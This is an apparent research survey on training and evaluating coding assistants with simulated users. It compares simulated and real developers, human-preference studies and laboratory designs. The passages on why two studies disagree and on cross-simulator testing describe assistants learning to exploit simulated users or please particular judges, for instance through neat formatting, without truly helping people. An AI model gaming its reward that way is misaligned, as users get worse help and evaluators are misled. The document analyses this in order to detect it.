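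Neither study shows how large the gap is between simulated and real programmers, and the first warns that its findings may not extend to coding. Developers often work out what they want by looking at a first version, while a customer asking about an order knows from the start. Developers can also read and run the code instead of relying on the assistant's description of it.

### What developers do between messages

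*An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated behaviour with that of professional programmers, though it covers actions in an editor rather than conversation. The researchers wanted to build assistants that offer help before anyone asks, by inferring a developer's intention from her recent actions. They recorded 1,246 experienced industry developers working on their own projects for three consecutive days, and collected about 4.63 million events. For each real trace (a sequence of edits, file switches, terminal commands and so on), they had a language model write a simulated one of the same length, given the developer's background and the same eight types of action.

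The simulated traces consisted mainly of editing and navigation, whereas selecting text or moving the cursor made up about 40% of real actions and switching views another 13%, which suggests that developers spend much of their time reading. Real developers alternated between bursts of activity and pauses, so the intervals between their actions clustered around a tenth of a second and again around tens of seconds, while simulated intervals clustered around one second. Real traces also contained more trial and error. One developer fixing a crash in a login function opened an unrelated configuration file, added a check, undid it, wrote a different one, saw a test fail and revised the code again. The simulated trace printed beside it, for another task, goes straight from opening the file to running the tests.

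This is strong evidence of a gap in surface behaviour, and the pairing rules out differences in trace length or developer background as the cause. It is weaker evidence about conversation, because writing a list of actions with invented timestamps is quite different from answering a question about tokenizers. The gap could still affect training. Models that Li and colleagues trained only on simulated traces became worse at predicting real intentions, although the same traces helped when models were trained on them first and then on real ones.

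### Logs of programmers at work

Simulator designers now have better records of real conversations to work from. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and records which lines of the committed code came from the agent, so researchers can see both the prompts developers wrote and the agent code they kept. About 59% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits.

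These developers were less easygoing than the users in τ-bench. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. A language model sorted the sessions by type of user, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects details. Others were vague requesters, who leave decisions to the agent, or mind changers, who redirect the work midway. Much of the training described earlier used a simulator that starts vaguely and then answers everything helpfully, which covers only part of this range.

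The sample is limited to early adopters who agreed to public logging, and about 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code. The logs may also miss sessions that people abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, the average success rating would drop from 73.2 to 65.9.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the simulated developers in *ToM-SWE* from a smaller collection of 453 sessions on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The users had consented to research. From these sessions they derived 15 developer profiles, each combining a style of interaction with coding preferences. A simulator with a terse profile will answer only one question at a time, and may refuse to answer if the agent asks too many. This is closer to the behaviour that matters for premise 1 than a polite tone is. However, GPT-5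 rewrote the users' messages in each profile's history to fit the profile, and privacy rules prevent release of the original sessions, so outsiders cannot measure what the rewriting changed. Zhou and colleagues also warn that simulated users may know too much and comply too readily.

*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-chat to build a benchmark with four types of user. A language model labelled the style of each session, and the researchers clustered the labels and reduced them to five dimensions: expertise, preference for detail, style of control, stability of goals and way of checking results. They divided users by expertise into non-coders, product managers, new developers and software architects, and gave each type the traits that were more common in its group than among users in general. This makes the types distinct but exaggerates them, because a trait can be more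 common than average in a group and still be rare there.

The simulated user is itself a coding agent that can inspect the repository and run the tests for each subtask. It keeps a score for its confidence in the assistant and leaves when the score reaches zero. Thirteen assistants worked with all four types on the same 30 long tasks:

| Simulated user | New-functionality tests passed at the end (%) | Turns per session |
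|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| Product manager | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| New developer | 35.6 | 25.8 |
| Software architect | 78.5 | 25.9 |

Changing the simulated user moved the pass rate by 55.5 points, while switching from the weakest of the thirteen assistants to the strongest moved it by 22.4. The design of the simulated developer therefore influences the score more than the design of the assistant does. The figures don't show that real non-coders would fare this badly, because a real non-coder cannot run hidden tests to check the work, and Deng and colleagues describe their simulator as only an approximation.

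Other benchmarks use the same source. *SWE-INTERACT* bases its simulator's persona on an analysis of thousands of SWE-chat messages. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) takes its user roles from behaviour in the same data, but cautions that the roles do not represent populations of users. Agreement between these benchmarks about an assistant is less independent than it looks, because they share one sample of early adopters.

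### Answers to questions that nobody asked

The main limitation is that the logs show $P(u \mid h)$ only for conversations $h$ that older assistants produced, so they hold answers only to the questions those assistants asked. More logs would not fix this. Baumann and colleagues found that the agents in their data rarely stopped to ask for clarification, so a simulator fitted to the logs has many examples of a developer correcting a wrong guess and few of a developer answering the question that would have prevented it.

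Newer assistants already ask for input more often, at least with simulated users. In the sessions run by Deng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 asked for the user's input in 55% of its turns. Researchers can't tell from logs of agents that seldom ask whether a developer would answer the eighth question of an afternoon as patiently as the first. The few questions in those logs are also unrepresentative, because the agent chose when to ask, perhaps only when it was stuck.

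Wang and colleagues observe that users largely adapt to agents and learn to phrase requests in ways that work, so even a developer's opening message depends on the assistant she is used to. A simulator that copies that message also copies a habit she formed with a different tool.

Kim and colleagues tested how simulators respond when an assistant departs from the recorded session. In each of 89 sessions, they identified actions the developer had objected to, then replayed the session with one agent instructed to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. With a faithful simulator, the agent avoiding them should meet more of the developer's goals with fewer messages from the user. That agent won 66.3% of comparisons with their simulator, which tracks what the developer wanted and why she made each request. With the scripted simulator it won 55.6%, which was not distinguishable from chance.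 The scripted replies had resembled real ones almost as closely (51.3 against 53.2), but the script had no message for the new situation. In 96% of its replays, the scripted simulator at some point just accepted what the agent had done or told it to continue. The test shows that a simulator can match recorded replies without reacting properly to a different assistant. However, it covers only objections that developers had already made, and cannot check a simulator's answer to a new question.

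Researchers have to ask developers new questions to learn how they answer them. An assistant in ordinary use could ask the developer a question at random moments while the researchers record whether she answers, what she writes and whether she leaves. Random timing matters because it includes ordinary turns as well as those when an older agent would have asked.

### Whether an imperfect simulator can still train a useful assistant

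Defenders of simulated training can accept most of this and reply that a simulator's purpose is to train assistants, not to reproduce real developers' behavior. Suh and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to measure a simulator's quality, and argue for judging it by how well the assistants it trains perform with people. The agents described earlier that trained with an idealized customer support this view, since they handled incomplete answers as well as agents trained on such answers did. However, judging a simulator this way requires a full training run and a study with people, whereas comparing it with logs can rule out a bad simulator before either begins.

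The reply is sound for some errors and not for others, as a small calculation shows. Let $q$ be the chance that the assistant's guess is right, and $p$ the chance that the developer gives a useful answer if it asks. Let $c$ be the cost of a question, measured in the same units as success. A guess is worth $q$. A question is worth $p + (1-p)q - c$, if a useful answer always leads to the right program and the assistant guesses otherwise. Asking is therefore better when

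$$p\,(1-q) > c$$

As an invented example, suppose the simulator answers usefully 95% of the time, real developers do so 50% of the time, and $c$ is 0.07. For a vague request with four equally likely meanings, $q$ is 0.25, and the left side is 0.71 with the simulator and 0.38 with real developers. Both values exceed $c$, so the simulator still teaches the assistant to ask when it should, even though it greatly overstates how often developers answer usefully. For a nearly clear request with $q$ at 0.9, the left side is 0.095 with the simulator and 0.05 with real developers. Only the simulator's value exceeds $c$, so training rewards a question that a real developer would be better off without.

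An assistant trained with an overly cooperative simulator should ask good questions when requests are vague but too many when they are clear. Wu and colleagues' assistant learned to ask about ambiguous questions but gave fewer direct answers to clear ones. This fits the prediction, although a reward for interactivity could have had the same effect.

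## What happened when people used simulator-trained assistants

Wu et al. and Suh et al. each gave simulator-trained assistants to more than 200 people, and their results partly conflict. In Wu et al.'s study, people rated an assistant trained with a role-play simulator higher than its base model and spent less time with it. In Suh et al.'s study, people liked an assistant trained that way no better than the untrained one, but they preferred an assistant trained with a learned simulator. Participants in both studies wrote prose, so the main tests of Premise 2, that the assistant learned to collaborate with its partner and not to exploit them, have been outside programming.

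### A writing study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each one to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each worker chose a topic and answered a few questions about it to form a rough idea of what to say. They then worked with one of three anonymous assistants: the base model, the base model prompted to ask questions, or the collaboratively trained model. The conversation had to last at least eight turns. Workers rated it every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction, all on a scale from 1 to 10.

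The headline results are a 17.6% increase in satisfaction and a 10.4% reduction in time, both compared with the base model. The satisfaction figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of people rated their document "very good" (9 or 10) with the trained model, compared with 39.3% with the base model. Those percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. With groups that small, a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data) runs from about zero to 35 points, so the real gain could be large or negligible. The share who rated their document at least "good" hardly differed, at 91.4% with the trained model and 88.5% with the base model. The evidence on engagement is a little firmer, with 63.8% finding the trained model highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the base model.

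Conversations averaged 28.4 minutes including breaks, so the trained model's 10.4% time saving over the base model is about three minutes. Its saving over the prompted model was 15.6%, which implies that people took about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the base model. The prompted model had been told to ask questions, and Wu and colleagues attribute the extra time to unnecessary ones. The trained model avoided this delay, which mildly supports premise 4 in writing tasks.

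The eight-turn minimum makes the times hard to interpret. An assistant normally saves time by getting someone to a finished document in fewer turns, but here people had to continue to turn eight even if they had a good draft by turn four. If most people stopped soon after the minimum, the recorded time mainly reflects how long each turn took, which depends on how much they had to read. In the simulated document tasks, the version trained with online DPO wrote about 2,000 tokens per conversation and the base model about 2,490, so shorter replies could account for a good part of the three minutes.

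The eight-turn minimum may have affected the ratings too. Ratings of the base model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the other two models rose. A writer who is happy with her draft at turn five still has three turns to fill, and an assistant that asks questions gives her something to say. One participant complained that the base model agreed with nearly everything and that "there was no discussion", though someone with a deadline might have welcomed that.

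The study also lacked an arm with equal single-turn training, so practice at writing documents could explain part of the gain.

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues asked a narrower question: if everything else stays the same, does the choice of simulator matter to people? They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, four times. Each run used the same algorithm and roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. The same two judge models read each conversation along with the user's goal and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Only the simulated user changed, and all four versions of it came from one 14-billion-parameter model:

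- The plain role-play simulator wrote every message itself, following the prompt that Wu and colleagues had used.
- The second version took its opening message from a real user in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and role-played the rest.
- The third also received a random persona in most conversations, such as an impatient user, one who makes many typing errors, or one who asks for things the assistant cannot do.
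- The learned simulator started from a real opening too, but the researchers had fine-tuned it on what users wrote in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

In the human study, 283 people recruited through the research platform Prolific wrote the same three kinds of text as in the earlier study. Each person compared two of three assistants: the untrained model, the one trained with plain role-play and the one trained with the learned simulator. For at least five turns, they read a reply from both assistants and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

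| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play training against no training | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Learned-simulator training against no training | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Learned-simulator training against plain role-play training | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means no preference. Training with plain role-play raised the assistant's score with its own simulator by 20 points out of 100, but people chose its replies no more often than the untrained model's. The interval allows a preference of up to five points. Participants often found this assistant thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more personal and attentive to context, though sometimes too long. It did have an advantage over the untrained model, but a modest one, since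 people still preferred the untrained model's reply about four times in ten.

The study measures which reply people prefer at each point in a conversation, not which assistant helps them produce a better document. If one assistant asks a good question and the participant picks that reply and answers it, the other assistant receives the same history, including the answer, and can use it in its next reply. Both assistants therefore get much of the benefit of a good question, so this design could miss the skill that collaborative training is meant to teach. A test of that skill has to let each assistant conduct its own conversation from beginning to end, as Wu and colleagues did.

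People also tried only the assistant trained with the plainest kind of role-play. The other kinds did better on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the final reply and judge models check it against a list of requirements. Suh and colleagues used different judge models from those in training. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 55.4% of comparisons against the untrained model. Its win rate was 59.9% when training used real openings, 61.3% when it also used personas, and 68.4% when it used the learned simulator. The order was the same for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that the result came from one lucky training run.

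Using a larger model for role-play did not close the gap. Assistants trained with newer 14- and 32-billion-parameter role-play models beat the untrained model in 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons, not clearly different from 61.3%. Using a learned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluent messages without becoming more like a person, whereas fine-tuning lets a larger model capture more of what people write. The role-play simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the learned one usually stopped where the real user had. These models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for role-play by today's best models.

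Even the best of these comparisons doesn't settle whether whole-conversation training helps. On WildBench, the assistant trained in single turns on real conversations beat the one trained on the 14-billion-parameter learned simulator in 49.3% of comparisons, which is a tie. The benchmark favours single-turn training because it requires exactly one reply, but nobody compared the two assistants by having people use them.

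### Why the two studies might disagree

Suh and colleagues used the same simulator prompt and modelled their human study on the earlier one, so the role-play instructions alone cannot explain the different results. The difference may come from the reward. Wu and colleagues scored documents partly by their similarity to a reference article and penalized length, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judges' ratings of helpfulness. An assistant can raise such ratings by being thorough and formatting its answers neatly, which is consistent with participants' complaints about bullet points. The training tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues trained and tested on document writing, whereas Suh and colleagues trained their assistants on general conversation. The two studies may also disagree less than they appear to, because the satisfaction result in the first is compatible with almost no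 effect.

If the reward caused this failure, coding assistants may be less prone to it, because unit tests are harder to game than a judge. They could still exploit the simulated developer, since a program earns the full reward even if it passes its tests only because the simulator volunteered every missing detail.

### Testing an assistant with an unfamiliar partner

Before recruiting participants, researchers can look for this kind of exploitation with the cross-simulator evaluation described earlier, which tests an assistant with simulated users other than the one it trained with.

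Scores with different simulators are not directly comparable, because some simulated users are harder to help than others. The useful quantity is the gain over the untrained assistant with the same simulated user. The scores that Suh and colleagues report give these gains, in points out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with learned simulator |
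|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 20.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Role-play with real openings | 19.6 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| Role-play with personas | 16.7 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Learned simulator | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Second learned simulator, used only for testing | 11.9 | 13.6 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

All four assistants look equally good with the plain role-play simulator and differ only with less cooperative simulators. The assistant trained with plain role-play loses about two fifths of its gain with the learned simulators, while the one trained with a learned simulator gains 20 points or more with every simulator. The last row is the hardest test because no assistant was trained with that simulator. That simulator's data came from later conversations with different chatbots, but from the same collection as the other learned simulator's data, which probably gives some advantage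 to the assistant trained with the other one.

Suh and colleagues compared the scores of two assistants turn by turn, one trained with the learned simulator and the other on role-play with real openings. The gap between them stayed about the same when the conversation partner was role-played. When the partner was the learned simulator, the gap widened in later turns because both scores fell, but the role-play-trained assistant's score fell much faster.

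The evaluation needs neither people nor further training of the assistant, and it correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. But it was too optimistic about the weaker one, which gained 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator and showed no detectable gain with people. The most likely reason is that the evaluation changed the simulated user but used the same judges as training, and an assistant can learn to please particular judges as well as particular simulated users. WildBench, which uses different judges, gave the same assistant only a slight advantage over the untrained model, which is closer to the result with people. A cross-simulator evaluation should therefore change the scoring as well as the simulated user. For code, it can score the assistant with hidden tests that weren't used in training.

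The coding results in *CollabLLM* have not had such a check. Wu and colleagues tested their assistant with the simulator they had used to train it. Its higher pass rate therefore corresponds to the first cell of the table above, where the assistant that later failed with people also did well.

### Does any of this carry over to code?

The only evidence on code from Suh and colleagues comes from WildBench. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the learned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with plain role-play. In coding and debugging, the two did not differ significantly. The assistant trained with the learned simulator also did not differ significantly from the untrained model on code-correctness requirements. The human study left out Python programming because the researchers wanted tasks that ordinary participants could do.

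Suh and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends much more on how well the assistant solves problems than on how it deals with the user. That is plausible for WildBench, where the assistant receives a finished history and writes one reply, but less convincing for tasks with a hidden goal. In ColBench, the programming benchmark described earlier, an untrained model solved about three times as many tasks when it could talk to the simulator as when it had to answer at once. The tasks had correct answers, but the assistant needed the conversation to find them. The training behind the WildBench result also rewarded replies judged helpful, without running any code. The lack of a difference on WildBench is therefore weak evidence against training with unit tests, and no evidence for it.

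Simulated users can also help a coding assistant too much by diagnosing the bug or supplying the code, a problem that hardly exists in writing tasks. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares a real user's messages with those of a simulator called Terra. The real user described a symptom, which was that the display did not update when he switched away from something green. Terra told the agent that a name in the code was a property, not a function, named the file containing the mistake, and later dictated the calls to insert. Across the evaluation, Terra included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did.

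An assistant trained with a partner like this could pass its tests without learning to find bugs from a description of what went wrong. Its gain would then be smaller with programmers who cannot or will not diagnose bugs themselves, and a cross-simulator evaluation might miss the problem if every simulator in it behaved the same way. Another possible check is to ask developers to judge simulated versions of themselves. Kim and colleagues showed users of Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, replays in which a simulated version of each user worked with off-the-shelf agents. The users marked each simulated reply as sounding like them, partly like them or not like them. None of the agents had been trained with the simulator, so the study bears on premise 1 but cannot test premise 2.

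### Simulated traces as a first course

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training with the behaviour of simulated and real developers, although nobody used the resulting models. Their models predicted a developer's intention from her recent actions in the editor. For example, a developer who writes a function for retrying failed calls and then opens the files that make those calls probably intends to use it there. A judge model checked whether each prediction matched the intention annotators had inferred from the record.

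Each of three models trained on simulated traces alone, on real traces alone, or on simulated traces followed by real ones. These are the percentages of correct first predictions on real traces:

| Training | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| Simulated traces | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.32 |
| Real traces | 5.84 | 4.93 | 3.76 |
| Simulated, then real traces | 7.63 | 6.52 | 5.21 |

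The decline after training on simulated traces alone was only about four of the 759 test cases per model, so it is safer to conclude that simulated training did not help than that it did harm. Training on real traces more than doubled every model's score. Training on simulated traces first added another 11 to 14 correct predictions per model, which suggests that simulated data can be useful preparation even when it is a poor substitute for real data. However, this gain may be due to the amount of training, because the models in the last row, which trained on both, received more training in total, and no model trained for equally long on real traces alone.

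If the pattern held for conversation, groups with few real developer sessions would do better to train with simulators first and use the real sessions last. However, predicting an intention from keystrokes is a different task from asking about it, and even the best predictions here are wrong more than nine times in ten.

### Programmers and their own work

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found only one randomized comparison in which real programmers used a simulator-trained coding assistant, the small laboratory study by Sun and colleagues. The search was not exhaustive, and companies may have run such comparisons without publishing them. Two published studies with programmers are closely related, but neither answers whether simulator-trained assistants help.

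In the first study, Zhou and colleagues followed 17 professional developers who used ToM-SWE in their everyday work for three weeks. ToM-SWE gives a coding agent a second agent that remembers the developer's habits and suggests how to interpret their requests, for instance by adding tests for any new function. The second agent relies on prompts and was not trained with a simulator, but it had been tested with simulated developers. In that test, the coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, solved 59.7% of tasks with the second agent and 18.1% without it.

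The developers recorded 209 sessions, in which the helper made 174 suggestions. They accepted 74.1% of the suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% after editing them, for a reported total of 86%. The study had no control arm, and Zhou and colleagues make no broad causal claims about productivity. A developer may accept advice to add tests because it would be sensible for anyone, whether or not the agent has understood her. A study could test whether that understanding matters by drawing some suggestions at random from another developer's profile and comparing the acceptance rates. Suggestions also did much worse when requests were extremely vague, although the simulated benchmark had used vague requests to produce its large gain.

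The second study did compare two assistants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a code-completion assistant to write only as far as the programmer's next real decision. They cut human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the text after each cut was. The assistant learned to supply the longest continuation whose estimated probability stayed above a set threshold. Training needed no simulated user or unit tests.

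Of 18 programmers, 78% (consistent with 14 people) preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The programmers accepted its suggestions 31% more often, received 38% fewer suggestions, and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues also tested the method with a simulated programmer, a 27-billion-parameter model called Gemma. An 8-billion-parameter assistant trained this way more than doubled the simulated programmer's success rate compared with the strongest alternative.

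Real and simulated programmers agreed about which method was better, which slightly supports using simulators to rank coding assistants. The result is less informative about training with simulators, because this assistant had no chance to adapt to the simulated programmer and so could not have learned to exploit its habits. The assistant's design also reflects a different view of what programmers want. Ellis and colleagues argue that clarifying questions interrupt people and can make the interaction burdensome, so their assistant stops early instead of asking.

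## Laboratory studies with programmers

In a laboratory study, researchers choose the tasks, assign the assistants at random and record every message, edit and test run. If programmers complete more of the same tasks with one assistant than with another, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the assistant caused it. The recordings help explain the difference by showing whether the assistant asked about the detail that mattered, how long the programmer took to answer and whether the answer changed the code. Premise 4, that the gain exceeds the time people spend on questions, is hard to test without such records.

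### One assistant each, or both in turn

In a between-person design, each participant uses only one assistant. Programmers differ greatly in speed, so this design needs many participants to detect a difference between assistants.

In a crossover design, each participant uses both assistants, one after the other. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) used the simplest version, in which one group experiences condition A and then B, and the other group B and then A. Reversing the order for half the participants is called counterbalancing, and it removes the effect of practice. As before, $\tau$ is the advantage of assistant $C$ over assistant $S$. Write $\pi$ for the improvement people make between the first period and the second. Participants who start with $C$ show an average difference of $\tau - \pi$ between the two assistants, and those who start with $S$ show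 $\tau + \pi$. Averaging the two groups gives

$$\frac{(\tau - \pi) + (\tau + \pi)}{2} = \tau$$

Researchers also have to counterbalance the tasks, because each participant does a different task with each assistant. With two assistants and two tasks, four groups cover every combination of assistant order and task order.

A crossover compares each participant with herself, so differences in skill largely cancel. If participants' results on the two tasks have a correlation of $\rho$, the crossover needs $(1-\rho)/2$ times as many people as a between-person study with one task each, or a quarter as many when $\rho = 0.5$.

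The saving in participants depends on the first assistant having no lasting effect on the programmer. A programmer who has just answered ten questions about special cases may mention special cases in her next request without being asked, which would make the second assistant look better than it is. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only about 3% of the analyses modelled this kind of carryover. The between-person design is safer for comparing an assistant that asks questions with one that doesn't, though it needs more participants.

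In either design, the best outcome measure is usually whether the final program passes tests hidden from both the participant and the assistant. If participants can see the tests, they can paste a failing one into the chat, which gives the assistant the requirement without a clarifying question.

### Giving participants a goal

A simulated developer's prompt contains a hidden goal, but a human participant's goal has to come from somewhere else. If researchers give her a full specification, she can pass it straight to the assistant, leaving an assistant trained to ask good questions with nothing to ask. Participants in *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) typically copied the task instructions into the chat. If researchers give her a vague description, the assistant has plenty to ask, but she doesn't know the answers.

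Take an invented task, a program that removes duplicate names from a guest list. The researchers want it to ignore capital letters, keep the most recent spelling and leave each guest in the position of the first entry. A participant who receives that sentence can paste it. One who is told only to tidy up the list has to make up an answer when the assistant asks whether Ana and ANA are the same guest, and the hidden tests may fail her for choosing differently from the researchers. There are at least four ways around this:

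| Remedy | What the participant receives | How she answers the question about Ana and ANA |
|---|---|---|
| A program to reproduce | A working guest-list program that she can run but not read | Enters both names and sees that one comes out |
| Examples without words | A picture in which the list "Ana, ben, ANA" becomes "ANA, ben" | Works it out from the picture |
| An interview first | A conversation about a guest list she really has to clean up | Remembers that some guests signed up twice |
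| Her own choice of goal | An invitation to build a guest-list tool she would like to use | Decides on the spot |

If researchers give a programmer a program to reproduce, she can run it to answer any question about its behaviour, including questions they didn't foresee, and they can run the same hidden tests on everyone's work. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) used a related method, in which 11 graduate students each had to convey target programs to three systems that write programs from examples. The systems accepted only examples, so the students couldn't hand over the target itself. With a chat assistant, researchers have to hide the program's code to prevent this. Running the program to find an answer takes longer than remembering what one wants, so this method exaggerates the time that answering questions takes.

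Examples are quicker to prepare. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) gave students examples of inputs and outputs because it studied how beginners describe problems in their own words, and a written description would have supplied an expert's words. However, more than one program can fit the same examples. The picture of the guest list shows how to treat capitals, but not whether "Ben" followed by a stray space counts as a second Ben. If the assistant asks about spaces, which is a good question, the participant has to guess the answer. Some goals are also hard to recognize without words. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), a study of spreadsheet users, considered showing a screenshot of the desired column, but this made the objective too difficult to infer.

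Interviewing participants about their own projects produces the most realistic answers, because participants draw on what they already know and want. Researchers can write tests from the interview before they assign an assistant. But each participant then has a different task, and some tasks are much harder than others, so the study needs more participants. The interview may also remind a participant of a problem such as double sign-ups, so that she mentions it in her first request and the assistant has less to ask.

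Letting participants choose the goal is easy, but the goal can then depend on the assistant. Someone whose assistant never mentions capitals may be satisfied with a list she would have rejected if she had thought about them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) shows another risk. Its participants decided who could review which papers in a paper-review system. One of them excluded anyone who had mentored or funded an author, although the system held no such data, and later admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of the assistant's questions.

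Asking programmers to reproduce a given program seems the best main method for testing collaborative training, because it combines real answers with shared tests. A smaller interview study could check how long people take to answer when they know what they want.

### Copilot against nothing, and one model against another

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the first and most widely cited controlled experiment on AI-assisted development, according to *Echoes of AI* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript with or without GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). However, only 35 of the 45 people with Copilot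 and 35 of the 50 without it completed the task and the survey, and the finishers in the two groups may have differed in skill. *Echoes of AI* also notes that the study has not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

The task description was a comment in the code file, and participants could see all twelve tests, so Copilot needed little information that only the programmer had. The study compared working with an assistant to working without one, so it cannot isolate the effect of the assistant's training.

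In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared models with one another. Each of 243 participants, mostly students, had 35 minutes to complete short tasks with either no model or one of seven, and private tests checked their code. The researchers treated the task description as the programmer's hidden intent by showing it to the participant but giving the model only what the participant entered. This compromise takes fewer resources than the four remedies, but a patient participant could still type out the whole description. Participants complained that the models lacked context, and one suggested that the assistant could ask clarifying questions.

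Participants without a model spent 400 seconds per task on average. Those using GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, while those using CodeLlama-7b, the smallest model, took 10 seconds more, though that increase was well within chance. No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed. Higher benchmark scores did not make people proportionally faster. In the chat conditions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and people completed tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it. Most conditions had only 25 to 35 people, and the confidence interval for the 8.3% figure runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, so a sizeable benefit remains possible.

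The result suggests that a higher pass rate with simulated developers may not bring an equal gain for real ones. Researchers cannot attribute the result to a training method, because GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama differ in many other ways. They could use the same set-up to test training by comparing two versions of one model, in the same editor, that differ only in how they were trained.

### Assistants that take the initiative

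More recent studies have examined proactive assistants, which offer help or ask questions before the programmer requests anything. In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had 65 students spend 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive ones, in random order. The proactive versions raised the share of tests passed by 12 to 18%. One of them made more suggestions at a time and waited 5 seconds between them instead of 20. It raised test results about as much as another version did, but only 47% of its users preferred it to the ordinary chat, compared with 80% and 90% for the other two. All the assistants used GPT-4o, so differences in training cannot explain the gain. Taking the initiative may not explain it either, because the proactive versions could also see the programmer's code, which the ordinary chat could not.

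In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 students used three versions of an assistant in counterbalanced order. One responded only to requests, and the other two also intervened on their own. All three used the same model and instructions, so the study compared ways of behaving and did not test differences in training. Participants spent 34.5 seconds interpreting each response from the request-only version and about 19 seconds with the proactive ones, but overall completion times did not differ significantly. They rated the proactive versions as much more disruptive, at 4.6 and 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the request-only version.

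The recordings and interviews showed why some interruptions went wrong. Pu and colleagues had designed the assistant to intervene when the programmer was idle, assuming she had attention to spare, but participants explained that they were often thinking hard at those moments. An assistant cannot learn to avoid this mistake by training with a simulated developer that is always ready to answer.

Aporia, the assistant in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, asks yes-or-no questions about design decisions and keeps a list of the answers. The study compared it with Claude Code, and its figures are consistent with 14 participants using both. Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions with Aporia, but reported no significant difference in workload. Afterwards, without access to the code, they described the rules their programs enforced. With Aporia, 4.7% of the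 rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. These results are encouraging for premise 4, though workload ratings can't replace recorded time. The two products also differ in design, and Aporia's list of decisions may have helped people remember their rules as much as its questions did. Neither the questions nor the list came from collaborative training.

### Agents against copilots

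*Code with Me or for Me?* compared two degrees of autonomy. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot worked for 40 minutes with it and 40 minutes with an agent on the OpenHands platform. They solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of a participant's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. Including the time the agent spent working raises the second figure to 27.9 minutes, so the agent saved effort only if people had something else to do while they waited.

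The difference in correctness is large, but it could come from the agent's ability to set up and debug software, from its interface or from its model, since participants could choose among several models in Copilot. Participants also typically pasted in the instructions, so neither assistant had much chance to benefit from asking questions. A collaboratively trained assistant could be more helpful with vague requests and still do no better than its rival in such a study.

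### A trained questioner, but no programming

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of training. It compared the questions a one-billion-parameter model asked before and after fine-tuning on 9,969 artificial examples of unclear requests and suitable questions. Student research assistants each judged ten pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which. They favoured the fine-tuned model for precision and focus in 68% of cases and for fit with the programming task in 45%.

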